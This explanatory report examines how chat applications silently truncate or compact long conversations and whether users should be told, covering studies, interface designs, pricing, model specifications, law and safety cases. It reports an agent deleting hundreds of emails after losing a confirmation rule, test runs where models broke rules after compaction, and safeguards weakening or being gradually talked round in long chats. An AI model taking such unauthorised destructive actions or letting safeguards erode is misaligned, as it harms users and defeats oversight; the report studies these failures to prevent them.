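General warnings seem to have little effect on how much people rely on AI. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) cites a randomised controlled trial titled *"ChatGPT can make mistakes" warnings fail*. The paper also describes an experiment in which a warning about AI as a source lowered people's general trust in AI but didn't reduce the influence of specific AI-generated misinformation on their reasoning. By analogy, a user could accept that assistants sometimes lose messages and still trust the recipe an assistant has just given them.

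In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) varied where a disclaimer appeared in short passages of advice and asked 52 people how much it had influenced them. On a scale of 1 to 5, the average was 3.40 for bold text at the end, 3.26 for a banner at the top and 3.23 for small text at the end. These differences weren't statistically significant. The average was still 3.12 when there was no disclaimer, so these self-reports are weak evidence of a disclaimer's influence. Some participants took a disclaimer as a sign of honesty, and one said it increased their confidence in the AI.

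In *Safety Nudges*, Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026) studied warnings in everyday use by building a browser extension in which a second model checks each reply from ChatGPT or Claude for problems such as overconfidence and flattery. For the first week, the extension recorded the problems without showing them to the 45 participants. In the second week, it displayed them under the replies. Nearly all participants said they had become more aware of the risks, but this awareness didn't necessarily lead to visible changes in behaviour.

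One week is too short to show much about habituation, which is when people stop noticing a warning they see repeatedly. Participants could also earn up to $40 for giving feedback on the warnings, so they had more reason than ordinary users to keep reading them. The extension flagged 44 percent of replies in the second week, so participants saw warnings often.

Elangovan and colleagues considered 14 kinds of problem, none of which was lost context. The extension itself shortens long conversations before checking them, sending the second model at most 12 recent messages and a count of the earlier ones it left out. A chat application could give its own model the same kind of placeholder. Because the second model doesn't see the earlier messages, it couldn't catch a recipe that broke a rule from the start of a long chat.

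Specific information works better than a general caution. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), 308 people answered difficult factual questions with help from AI answers that the researchers had prepared. Explanations in general made participants rely more on both right and wrong answers. But they relied less on wrong answers when these came with sources or when the explanations were visibly inconsistent. These results favour notices that point to something the user can check, such as a particular message the model no longer has.

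The concern about habituation comes from older fields. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) cites a 2016 article, *From Warning to Wallpaper*, on why the brain gets used to computer security warnings. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) cites a 2017 study of repeated alerts and alert fatigue in clinical software. An application that drops an exchange with every new question could easily cause the same problem if it notified users each time.

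None of these experiments tested a notice telling users that a chat has lost earlier messages. Such a notice may work better than a general disclaimer because it reports a particular event and suggests an obvious response, but this is a guess.

### One lost allergy, four designs

Suppose a parent begins a meal-planning chat with "My daughter is allergic to nuts, so leave them out of everything". As in the earlier example, the application keeps 20,000 tokens of conversation and each exchange takes 500. By the 60th question, it has dropped the first 20 exchanges, including the message about the allergy. The parent now asks for a birthday cake recipe.

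| Design | What the parent sees | What the parent can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed disclaimer | "In long chats, the assistant may lose earlier messages" | Repeat the allergy, if they think of it | It looks the same when nothing is missing |
| Usage meter | 98 percent full | Repeat the allergy or start a new chat | It doesn't show what has gone |
| Line where the model's view begins | A line after exchange 20, with the allergy above it | Repeat the allergy | It is 39 exchanges up the screen |
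| Readable summary with pinned instructions | "No nuts (allergy)" beside the message box | Correct the list if it is wrong | The model may still ignore it |

The disclaimer can at least introduce an idea missing from all four views in the interviews. It would probably work best if it appeared when the parent typed the allergy, with advice to repeat important rules in a long chat, because by the 60th question the parent may no longer notice it.

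A meter is most useful before anything is lost. At the 35th question it would read about 86 percent, and a parent who understood it could repeat the allergy in time. From the 40th question on, it would stay at 98 percent no matter how many exchanges the application dropped. If the meter instead counted the whole transcript and could exceed 100 percent, it would read 148 percent at the 60th question. This would look odd, but it would show that the conversation no longer fits.

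The line corrects the mistaken belief by dividing the messages the model still has from those it doesn't. Dartmouth Chat already uses a similar divider for summarised messages. But the parent has to scroll up to find the line, so the application would also need a notice near the message box. If that notice appeared every time the line moved, the parent would have seen 20 of them by the 60th question. It would be better to show one when the line first appears, and another only when an important instruction is about to cross it. The line could also falsely reassure the parent about the messages below it, which the model can still fail to use.

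Pinned instructions are the only one of the four designs that can help a parent who notices nothing, as long as the application includes them in every model input. The automatic extractor that Wang and colleagues tested kept only about nine in ten instructions, so the application should display each new pin as soon as the parent sends the message. The parent would then see if "allergic to nuts" had become "prefers nut-free desserts", or if nothing had been pinned. Showing the pin without asking for approval would also avoid the confirmations that MemoSync's users disliked.

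The list should be short and separate from the summary. The MemoSync participants who had the shared file show what can happen when everything goes into one long document. The summary could stay collapsed until the parent wants to know what the assistant remembers about something such as last week's dinners. Since the model might still suggest almonds, the application could also check each recipe against the pinned items before showing it.

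For a serious allergy, pinned instructions look like the best choice, and the line is a good addition because it covers everything nobody thought to pin. But this ranking relies on studies of other kinds of notice. A direct test would randomly assign people to the four designs and count how many mention the allergy again or reject the almond cake. It would need to include chats with nothing missing, to see how often each design causes needless worry, and run for several weeks, to see which notices people stop reading.

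## Why companies say little, and what obliges them to say more

Dartmouth Chat already shows users which messages the model no longer has in full, so larger companies could probably do the same. Their prices, advertising and release notes show several pressures to keep chats free of visible interruptions. These pressures are documented, but it is only an inference that they are why the companies say so little.

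### What a long conversation costs to run

According to ChangeRadar's *OpenAI*, OpenAI charged developers $5 per million input tokens for GPT-5.5 in August 2026. Cached text, which OpenAI has recently processed and kept ready, cost $0.50 per million tokens. A history of 200,000 tokens therefore adds $1 to each question at the full price and 10 cents at the cached price. At these prices, 200 such questions would use up a $20 monthly subscription even if the whole history was cached, though OpenAI's own costs aren't public and may be lower.

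This is a good reason to shorten very long conversations, but dropping one exchange at a time can cost more than keeping everything. Caching generally works only while the beginning of the input stays the same. In the illustrative chat, the 41st question pushes out the first exchange, so the model must reprocess everything after the system instructions. That input costs about 10 cents. On a model with a larger window, keeping all 40 exchanges would cost about 1.5 cents, because most of the text would be cached. Keeping everything stays cheaper until the history is nearly ten times as long, unless the user pauses long enough for the cache to expire. Compaction avoids the problem by changing the beginning once and then leaving it unchanged for many exchanges.

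Companies may shorten conversations to save money, but that doesn't explain why they don't tell users, since showing a notice costs almost nothing. They might not want to draw attention to the fact that they are cutting costs, but this is a guess.

### Memory as a paid feature

In June 2026, OpenAI's pricing page offered "Longer memory" on the Go plan, "Expanded memory and context" on Plus and "Maximum memory and context" on Pro. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Go, now available worldwide* (2026) lists their US prices as $8, $20 and $200 a month.

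The advertising blurs saved memory with the context window. In the January announcement, OpenAI lists a longer "memory and context window" as one benefit of Go and explains that it helps ChatGPT remember details about the user over time. That describes saved memory, but someone worried about losing their first instruction needs a larger context window.

It is also unclear how much more context Plus provides than Go, the less expensive plan. OpenAI promised Plus subscribers higher context limits than Go in January, and "expanded" context in June. But its September price list showed the same context windows for both plans. By those figures, a Go subscriber who upgraded might have gained saved memory or better models, but no more room for a long chat.

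OpenAI sells different context windows with different plans, so it has reasons both to mention the limit and to hide it. A notice about lost messages could offer an upgrade, as the pop-up that one ChatGPT user remembered apparently did. But it would also remind paying customers that their own plans have limits, and prompt users to compare their windows with those that companies advertise to developers. GPT-5.5 accepts about 1.05 million tokens through OpenAI's developer interface, 39 times the window that free ChatGPT users had in June. Nothing public shows how OpenAI weighs these considerations.

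### Fewer interruptions

According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, a March 2026 update to GPT-5.3 Instant reduced "unnecessary dead ends, caveats" and phrasing that could interrupt the flow of conversation. OpenAI attributes the change to user feedback. The update concerned general style, not notices about context, but a team with that feedback would have reason to expect complaints about a new warning. A model trained to use fewer caveats might also be less likely to add that it can't see the start of the chat. No company has published a test of whether such notices would drive users away.

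Companies also promote compaction as a strength. In November 2025, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as a model that uses compaction to work coherently across several context windows. In September 2026, it released the Agents API for developers who build agents. OpenAI's Japanese release notes (*リリースノート*) list context compaction among the jobs that OpenAI takes over. This saves developers work, but it also moves the decision about what to keep further from the person who gave the instructions.

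OpenAI's coding tool Codex interrupts users who reach 90 percent of their five-hour usage limit and offers to switch them to a smaller model. OpenAI has to tell users about the limit at some point, because reaching it would otherwise stop their work. Users can keep chatting after an assistant loses earlier messages, so companies can much more easily leave that loss unmentioned.

### Technology that disappears, and seams worth seeing

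Designers have a respectable argument for hiding machinery. In 1991 Mark Weiser, a computer scientist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, began his article *The Computer for the 21st Century* by claiming that "the most profound technologies are those that disappear". His example was a car with 22 electric motors, which start the engine, clean the windscreen and lock the doors. A driver who paid close attention might notice each motor come on, but Weiser saw no point in doing so.

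In *Seamful and Seamless Design in Ubiquitous Computing* (2003), Matthew Chalmers and Ian MacColl argued for showing users some of how a system works. A seam is a place where parts of a system meet imperfectly, such as the edge of a wireless network. They point out that Weiser himself came to think seamlessness was a misleading goal and spoke of systems with "beautiful seams". Chalmers and other colleagues later built a game in which players gathered virtual coins outdoors but could bank them only within wireless coverage, so players who knew where the coverage ended could plan around it.

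Upol Ehsan and colleagues applied this idea to AI in *Seamful XAI* (2022). They had 43 AI practitioners and users imagine how a system might fail, trace each failure to a seam, and work out how information about the seam could help the user. The design exercise helped participants foresee harms and identify their causes, but it doesn't show that people make better decisions when a finished product reveals its seams.

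In a long chat, the seam is the point before which the model no longer has the user's original words. Weiser's car example suggests showing it only when knowing about it would change what the user does. Drivers don't need to know about the motors because they would do nothing differently. Nor would a user who learned that the model had lost an old joke about the weather, but one who learned that it had lost "do not delete anything until I confirm" would repeat the rule. By this test, the two sides of the design debate agree more than their slogans suggest. Most truncation can stay hidden, but the product should disclose any loss that would change what the user does next, and the application has the difficult task of identifying those losses.

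### The best case for saying nothing

A notice like "14,200 tokens removed" is accurate, but few users would know what it refers to or what to do about it. A notice is also a distraction if the lost text no longer matters, and there is good evidence that much of it doesn't.

Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, had four models answer the same questions from 350 real conversations with different amounts of the history. GPT-5 compared each answer with the one written from the full conversation. A human reviewer agreed with GPT-5's judgment of quality in 74 of 80 sampled cases. The table shows how many models gave answers with less history that were better than, statistically as good as, or only slightly worse than their answers from the full conversation.

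| What the model received besides the new question | Models with comparable quality |
|---|---|
| All user messages, and a one-sentence summary of each reply | 3 of 4 |
| Only the latest exchange | 3 of 4 |
| All user messages, with a placeholder for each reply | 1 of 4 |
| Nothing | 0 of 4 |

The first two methods often matched the full conversation with about an eighth of the text. One reason is that the model could answer 36.4 percent of the users' later messages without any earlier text. Another 30.5 percent gave concrete feedback on an earlier reply, such as a request to use a different programming language, and many of those needed little of the history.

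Removing old replies can improve a model's answers. In one conversation, the user asked for code that used one statistical method and later asked to switch to another. With its earlier reply still in its context, the model carried over a setting from the first method and introduced a bug. Huang and colleagues found similar errors in 14.3 percent of GPT-5.2's replies. When they replaced the model's old replies with unrelated text of the same length, every flagged case in the three most common categories disappeared. A notice that presented all dropped text as a loss would therefore mislead some users.

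Kim and Koch (2026), in *How Much Conversation History Does an AI Agent Need?*, measured the trade-off with 1,100 questions about long synthetic conversations. A search system ranked passages from each conversation, and the model received between 1 and 20 of them. Using three passages instead of ten saved 67.8 percent of the tokens and lowered the average score from 48.9 to 43.4 out of 100. Using twenty instead of ten nearly doubled the tokens and raised the score by 2.4 points. A company that looked only at these averages could reasonably decide that sending most of the history isn't worth the price.

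The scores may not reflect how often the answers were right. Kim and Koch found that one question had a reference answer of about 30 months, but its marking scheme required 33. They also checked the scoring more widely but couldn't establish how many answers were correct.

### What the averages leave open about standing instructions

Losing a standing instruction can do harm even when the user's next question is self-contained. "Suggest a dessert" would count towards the 36.4 percent, although the user's nut allergy should rule out some answers. Huang and colleagues classified only whether a question makes sense on its own, not whether an earlier instruction applies to it.

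Their best method shortens the assistant's replies but keeps every user message word for word, so a rule typed by the user would survive. It would not survive ordinary truncation or a typical compaction. The method that kept only the latest exchange removed early instructions and still did well, but GPT-5 judged quality mainly by how well each reply addressed the current question. The conversations were also only five to ten exchanges long, whereas the application in the illustrative chat drops nothing before the 41st question.

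Averages also hide rare, serious failures. A shorter history might slightly improve 99 answers but lead the assistant to delete the user's files on the hundredth, and the average would still look good.

When the model in Kim and Koch's study received three passages instead of ten, scores on questions about following earlier instructions fell by 10.5 points, about twice the overall drop. This breakdown by question type is descriptive and has the same scoring problem, but it suggests that instructions depend more than most content on how much history the model gets.

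In a second experiment, they tested a policy of keeping all user messages plus the last three messages from either side. The kept text contained everything needed in all 64 cases where the user stated a choice directly, and in none of the 64 where the user accepted an earlier offer from the assistant. This follows from the design, because the policy removes the offer and leaves only the acceptance. A standing instruction could easily be lost the same way. If the assistant asks "Shall I check with you before deleting anything?" and the user replies "Yes, always", an application that keeps only the user's words keeps the reply but loses the question that stated the rule.

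These studies support dropping a lot of text without telling the user, particularly the assistant's own long replies. They don't show that an application can safely drop the user's rules or anything needed to understand them.

### What OpenAI asks of its models

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. The October 2025 version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), acknowledges with unusual directness that ChatGPT truncates conversations that grow too long for the model, favouring the newest and most relevant information, and that "the user may not be aware of this truncation". The passage does not go on to instruct the model to tell the user.

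The same document has strong rules on honesty. Models shouldn't lie by omission, which OpenAI defines as deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding of the truth. They should be forthright about their capabilities, especially anything a reasonable user might find "surprising or consequential". Losing a user's first instruction fits that description well. OpenAI also advises models to express uncertainty whenever doing so would or should influence the user's behaviour, which is close to the test implied by Weiser's car example.

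But these rules have little force against truncation, for several reasons:

- A model can't deliberately withhold a fact it doesn't have. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user sends a blurry photo of a pill bottle and the assistant admits that it can't make out the label. The model can see that the photo is blurry, whereas plain truncation leaves nothing to see.
- The model has to follow the instructions "in the input conversation". Once the application has removed the rule about deleting, the rule is no longer among them, so a model that then deletes files may still be following the Spec's procedure for choosing which instructions apply.
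- The honesty rule is a default that explicit instructions from OpenAI, a developer or the user can override. An application could tell the model not to mention that a summary has replaced old messages.
- The rules apply to the model, while the application does the truncating and knows what it removed.

For its own products, OpenAI separately promises people transparency into the important rules and reasons behind the models' behaviour. It fulfils this promise mainly by publishing the Spec. Users can read there what rules the model should follow, but not which of their messages it received.

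OpenAI has since revised the document. In August 2026 it added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits", according to its release notes. In October, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a version organised around five values.

Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that honesty and transparency now mean being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. It also describes a new subsection on how conversations and memories should inform the model's view of what people want. Such guidance makes a complete conversation more important, because the model can draw only on the part it receives. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged the new and old versions "philosophically and practically similar".

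A duty to be clear about limits would work much better if the application gave the model the facts about them. OpenAI already does something like this for the identity of the active model. In October 2025, when ChatGPT had begun to move some sensitive conversations between models automatically, OpenAI said that it would continue to tell users which model was active if they asked. It could also tell users who ask which message is the earliest still in the model's context.

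### What Anthropic asks of Claude

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, sets a similar standard. Claude should share relevant information unless other considerations outweigh doing so, and should not create false impressions, even with technically true statements. An assistant that knows it is working from a summary would create a false impression by replying "I'm keeping all your preferences in mind."

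The constitution also protects users from the businesses that build products on Claude. Claude should tell users what it can't help with, even if a business instructs otherwise, so that they can look for help elsewhere. If a user asks for the exact wording of a lost message, Claude should arguably say that it can't provide it. But this rule, like OpenAI's, covers what the model says and doesn't require the application to show a notice.

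### What the law requires

None of the main laws on chatbots requires a company to tell users that a conversation has lost its early messages. The most closely related duties require companies to disclose other information or to inform someone other than the user.

| Law | Who must receive information | What they must learn |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | People who interact with an AI system | That it is an AI, unless this is obvious |
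| EU AI Act, Article 13 | Organisations that use high-risk systems | The system's capabilities and limitations |
| EU AI Act, Article 53 and Annex XII | Companies that build products on a general-purpose model | The model's capabilities and limitations, including the maximum size of its input |
| California's companion-chatbot law (SB 243) | Users of companion chatbots | That the chatbot is not human, if they might think otherwise |

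Annex XII comes closest to requiring disclosure, because it names context window length as an example of what the documentation must cover. Lawmakers evidently saw that companies need this number to build a reliable product on a model. But those companies don't have to pass it on to users, who couldn't work out from it when the product shortens their conversation. Article 13 is better suited to explaining limitations, but it applies to high-risk uses such as screening job applicants, not to ordinary chats about recipes or email.

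Consumer law is broader and could cover some cases. Under the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, a business misleads by omission if it leaves out material information that the average consumer needs to make an informed decision about a transaction, and the omission is likely to change that decision. Hiding the information or presenting it unclearly can also count as an omission.

The directive applies more clearly to the pricing page than to the chat window, because choosing or renewing a plan is a transaction and asking another question in a long chat usually isn't. A customer could argue that context limits are material because OpenAI offers more context as a reason to pay. OpenAI could reply that it publishes the window sizes and explains in a footnote that other text also takes up space in the window. A court would then have to decide whether an average consumer could learn from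 this that early instructions may disappear.

A second EU law, the directive on digital content and services, requires a service to have the features that are normal for its type and that consumers can reasonably expect, taking the company's public statements into account. It can also cover services for which people provide personal data instead of paying money. A company could argue that dropping old messages is normal because all assistants do it. The customer could answer that nobody can reasonably expect an assistant to drop messages that are still on the screen.

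In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive and unfair practices, and a company's silence can be unfair without being deceptive. International Harvester knew that hot fuel could spray from some of its tractors and had not adequately warned owners. In 1984 the FTC decided that this silence wasn't deceptive, because saying nothing made no claim about the tractors. The FTC found it unfair, however, because the injuries were serious, owners couldn't reasonably avoid them, and no benefit outweighed them.

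By that reasoning, silence about truncation would be hard to challenge as deception. A promise that a product keeps long conversations "without losing important context" would be easier to challenge, because it is a claim about the product. An unfairness case would need evidence of substantial injury. Deleted files or an allergic reaction might qualify if the user had no reasonable way to foresee the danger, but a forgotten preference for British spelling wouldn't.

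California's companion-chatbot law, signed in October 2025, is the most specific about what must appear during a conversation. It covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship across multiple interactions, so continuity is part of the legal definition. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must by default remind them at least every three hours that it isn't human and that they should take a break. Legislators therefore accepted that a notice can be worth interrupting a chat, but they didn't require one when the chatbot no longer has access to what the user said at the start.

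## The safety case for telling users, tested against the objections

With no clear legal duty to tell users about lost messages, the case for doing it depends on whether it would prevent harm. The argument has five premises:

1. Users rely on early facts and instructions staying in force.
2. Applications sometimes drop or alter them without a visible sign.
3. The loss can cause harm.
4. A timely notice lets users prevent some of that harm.
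5. The notice costs less than the harm it prevents.

If all five are true, telling users is better than saying nothing. It may still not be the best option, because keeping an instruction might do more good than telling users it was lost.

### How well the evidence supports the argument

The evidence that users rely on their early messages is indirect. Summer Yue counted on her instruction to wait, and none of the four views of memory that researchers found in interviews included the possibility that a chat could lose its earliest messages. Nobody seems to have measured how many people in long chats depend on something they typed at the start.

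There is much better evidence that applications lose text without showing it. OpenAI's Model Spec acknowledges that ChatGPT truncates long conversations and that users may not know. In experiments, summaries lost 19 to 83 percent of users' instructions, depending on the study.

The evidence of harm is strong for agents in tests and thin elsewhere. Chen repeated the rule-breaking experiment in software for building agents. One component of Microsoft's AutoGen keeps only the latest messages, so it always dropped the rule, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash broke it in all 20 runs. In the main experiment, the same model broke rules more often after compaction (59 percent of runs) than when it had never received them (37 percent). Chen suggests that the summary makes the pending task look routine while leaving out the rule. Each percentage comes from only 27 runs, so the difference could be due to chance.

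The weakest premise is that a notice would help, because no study has tested one. The inbox experiment gives a rough upper limit. Repeating the rule after compaction cut the sessions with unauthorised deletions from 30 in 100 to 13. A perfect notice, which every user read and acted on immediately, would therefore have prevented deletions in about 17 sessions. If only a share r of users acted on it, the expected number of sessions with deletions would be

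30 − 17r

which is 21.5 when half of users respond.

The same figures show when a notice is worth its cost. If H is the harm from an unauthorised deletion and c is the cost of reading the notice, the notice pays off when

0.17 × r × H > c

With r at one half, a notice is worthwhile if the harm is at least about 12 times the burden of reading the notice. If reading it takes ten seconds, the harm has to be worse than about two minutes of trouble. A notice is easily justified when the user could lose hundreds of emails, but not when the only harm is a reply in American spelling.

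However, r will fall if the application shows notices too often. A needless notice wastes the seconds it takes to read and makes users more likely to ignore the next one. If this lowered r to one in ten, the harm would have to be worth about ten minutes.

### An agent that can delete, send or pay

A notice would have helped Yue only if she had read it before the first deletion. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent*, an AI-generated summary of the incident, reports that hundreds of emails were deleted. Many agents resume work immediately after compaction without waiting for the user. In the inbox experiment, the agent always resumed with a message from the user, who could repeat the rule in it, so the estimate of 17 sessions is probably too high for an agent that runs unattended.

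The application could instead preserve the rule, which requires nothing from the user. Chen compared four ways of shortening a conversation. Models broke rules in 38 percent of runs when the software dropped the oldest messages, 36 percent when it made layered summaries and 26 percent when it made an ordinary summary. They broke none when it kept the oldest turn along with the latest ones. In the illustrative chat, keeping the first exchange would use only 500 of the 20,000 tokens, and the application would drop the second exchange instead. This preserves rules given in the first message, but it doesn't help with a rule given in the fifteenth.

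A separate list of rules covers those too. When Chen pinned the relevant rule among 15 unrelated ones, three models followed it in all 60 runs, which is evidence against the worry that a long list might bury the rule that matters. Wang and colleagues' extractor also handles some rules that users state indirectly. It reads the assistant's previous message to work out what a phrase like "do that going forward" refers to, so it could in principle recover the rule behind "Yes, always".

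Keeping a clearly stated rule in context is better than telling the user it was lost, since the notice at best prompts the user to do what the application could have done itself. But an agent can break a rule that is still in its context, as it did in 13 sessions of the inbox experiment.

An action that is hard to undo therefore still needs a confirmation button, and the best place for the notice is next to it. The notice could read: "The assistant is about to delete 312 emails. It is working from a summary of your earlier messages, which contains no rule about deleting." The user would see this while they can still stop the deletion. Using one button for the whole batch would also avoid 312 separate confirmations, which people would soon click through without reading.

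Users still need to see the list of preserved rules, because only they know which instructions they meant to last. Wang and colleagues told their extractor to keep an instruction only if it would clearly still apply after the user moved on to an unrelated question, and to discard uncertain cases. That keeps the list short, but it might drop a hesitant instruction that was meant to last, such as "I'd rather you checked with me about the older ones."

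### A medical or legal chat that loses an early fact

Suppose a user begins by mentioning that they take warfarin, a blood thinner, then discusses a knee injury for 60 exchanges and asks which painkiller to buy. Ibuprofen is a common suggestion for a sore knee, but it can cause dangerous bleeding in people who take warfarin. If the application has dropped the first 20 exchanges, the assistant can no longer see the mention of warfarin and may suggest ibuprofen.

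An assistant can sometimes tell that a fact is missing. If a user gave the date they received court papers and later asks for the deadline to respond, an assistant that has lost the date can't work out the deadline, so a careful one will ask. But the painkiller question seems complete without the warfarin, and some legal questions have the same problem. Most countries have rules on how much notice a landlord must give, so an assistant that has lost the user's country could confidently give the wrong country's rule.

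People do act on this kind of advice, and some lawsuits blame OpenAI for the results. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medicine that was keeping her alive. In Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*, a man says ChatGPT's advice led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the lungs. These are allegations about bad advice, and neither report mentions lost messages. They show how much can depend on an answer, but not how often a missing fact makes an answer dangerous. Nobody seems to have measured that, so this part of the argument relies on an analogy with agents.

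Preserving works less well for facts than for rules. Wang and colleagues told their extractor to skip background facts that don't imply a rule, so it would probably ignore "I take warfarin" and keep "never suggest anything that is unsafe with warfarin". Users can phrase important facts as rules to preserve them, but few would know to. A health product could look for medicines, allergies and diagnoses instead, but it would still have to decide which facts to keep before anyone had asked the question that made them important.

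This gap in preservation makes a notice more valuable, because the user still knows the missing fact, can repeat it in three words, and can avoid the harm until they take the tablet. The assistant can put the notice in its reply: "I no longer have the start of our conversation. Before I suggest a painkiller, could you tell me which medicines you take and whether you have any medical conditions?" To write this truthfully, the model needs a placeholder showing that messages are missing.

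This timing also addresses much of the concern about frequent notices, because the assistant would ask about medicines once, when its answer depended on them, instead of showing a banner for every dropped exchange. An unnecessary question would do little harm, since pharmacists ask regular customers the same thing. The main risk is that users would think their reply had restored everything the assistant had lost.

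### When safeguards weaken in a long emotional conversation

On 26 August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI over the death by suicide of their 16-year-old son Adam, who had confided in ChatGPT. They allege that ChatGPT helped him plan his death. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), published the same day, acknowledged that the company's safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". In its example, ChatGPT correctly suggests a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages eventually gives an answer that goes against its safeguards.

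OpenAI attributed this problem to parts of the model's safety training degrading as the conversation grows. This differs from losing messages because the training is built into the model, so the application can't truncate it. Its effect could weaken while every message is still in the context window, as with in-window degradation. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (2026) describes another way safeguards can fail, in which a user gradually persuades the model to bypass its rules over one long conversation or several.

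Lost messages could still make the problem worse. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) explains that a request can look harmless in a new chat when the signs of distress were in an earlier one. A single chat that had dropped the user's first disclosure would lack the same context. How often this happens isn't known, and OpenAI's August statement doesn't mention truncation.

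### The lawsuits over ChatGPT and self-harm

OpenAI denies responsibility for Adam Raine's death. Its lawyers told the court that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). Those referrals don't settle the dispute, because OpenAI itself gave the example of a model that first refers someone to a hotline and later breaks its safeguards.

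The case is now one of many. California has coordinated cases from four counties in a single proceeding in San Francisco, according to *Case Update* by the Tech Justice Law Project, which has brought several of the suits. The coordinated cases all allege that GPT-4o, an older ChatGPT model, is a defective product. In July, Swift (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* that lawyers expected about two dozen suits to become 50 or more, and that the litigation could last for years.

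*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes suits that eight state attorneys general filed on 14 October, four months after a similar one from Florida. Their main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety. They also argue that it falsely presented ChatGPT as "trustworthy and reliable". That second charge could in principle cover an assistant that drops instructions without telling the user, but the article describes other harms, such as violence, suicide, delusions and dangerous medical advice.

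### What companies have changed and measured since

After the Raine suit, OpenAI announced controls that let parents receive alerts and limit how teenagers use ChatGPT. *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* also announced that OpenAI would soon send some sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which it had found apply safety guidelines more consistently.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) reported that an update had led to 65 to 80 percent fewer responses that fell short of the company's standards. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* adds that appropriate responses in the suicide-related tests rose from 77 to 91 percent, and that OpenAI put the new model's reliability in longer, more challenging conversations at over 95 percent.

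OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* explains that the company built its mental health tests around cases its existing models handled badly. A model could therefore do worse in these tests than in typical conversations, and its failure rates don't measure how many real conversations go wrong.

By May 2026, OpenAI was measuring whether ChatGPT recognised danger that became clear only gradually. It reported that safe responses in long single conversations had improved by 50 percent in cases involving suicide and self-harm and by 16 percent in those involving harm to others. It didn't give the starting rates. If the starting rate were 40 percent, a 50 percent improvement would raise it to 60 percent, or to 90 percent if OpenAI meant percentage points. OpenAI also didn't compare responses to the same request early and late in a conversation, which would directly test whether safeguards still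 weaken with length.

Anthropic's *Protecting the well-being of users* does give the underlying rates. In multi-turn conversations about suicide and self-harm, Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86 percent of scenarios and Sonnet 4.5 in 78 percent, compared with 56 percent for the older Opus 4.1. Anthropic also tests whether Claude can correct course in real conversations that have already become concerning. This second test is closer to the problem OpenAI described, since a new scenario doesn't include a long history of earlier mistakes.

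These companies all tested their own models, and their tests aren't comparable. Together, the results suggest that newer models handle these conversations considerably better, but they don't show that the weakening is gone.

### Why a notice is the wrong remedy here

It would be hard to know when to show a notice about weakening safeguards. *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026) compared a safety system's judgments with those of human annotators. When at least two annotators agreed that a conversation contained a risk, they placed its start at the same turn only 61.3 percent of the time. But the system and the annotators agreed almost perfectly on whether a conversation contained a risk. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) cites work showing that risk can build gradually and escape checks of individual replies. A check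 of the whole conversation therefore looks more promising than a warning tied to a particular message.

The larger difficulty is that the safety case depends on users being able to repair the loss. They can if the assistant has forgotten a knee injury, but someone in distress largely can't. If a notice said "Safety features may be less reliable in this chat", that person would have to guard against the assistant they had turned to for support. The same notice could encourage someone who was trying to get round the safeguards to keep going. A notice that the assistant had lost the beginning of the chat might be more useful, but the person in distress would have to repeat a painful disclosure, and they might take the notice as a rejection.

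The company has to make the repair instead. *Beyond Simulations* (2026) studies Ash, a mental health chatbot with a second safety system that is independent of the model's own handling of risk and trained on data from real use. This system could catch a dangerous conversation even if the model's own behaviour had weakened. It would still need the relevant messages, so an application that drops old text from the model input should keep that text available to the safety system.

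OpenAI's "safety summaries" preserve this kind of information between chats. They are short notes about earlier signs of serious risk, which OpenAI keeps for a limited time and uses only when relevant. In more than 4,000 evaluations, they averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. Some notes therefore probably contain errors, and a note that wrongly recorded a plan to hurt someone could lead ChatGPT to refuse ordinary requests. OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention any way for users to read or correct the notes.

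A simple interruption may still be useful if it doesn't require users to understand the problem or judge how well the model is working. ChatGPT already suggests breaks during very long sessions, which could shorten the conversations in which safeguards are least reliable.

### Whether a notice moves the blame to the user

A company might also use a notice to protect itself. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit* reports that, in the Raine case, OpenAI pointed to terms of service under which people use ChatGPT "at your sole risk" and agree not to rely on its output as their only source of truth. A company could make the same argument about lost context. If its application had warned the user that the first 20 exchanges were gone, the company could blame the user for the deleted files.

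The law might partly support that argument. In the tractor case, the FTC reasoned that silence was unfair partly because owners couldn't reasonably avoid the injury. A notice makes an injury easier to avoid, at least in theory, so it could weaken a user's case even if they never saw it.

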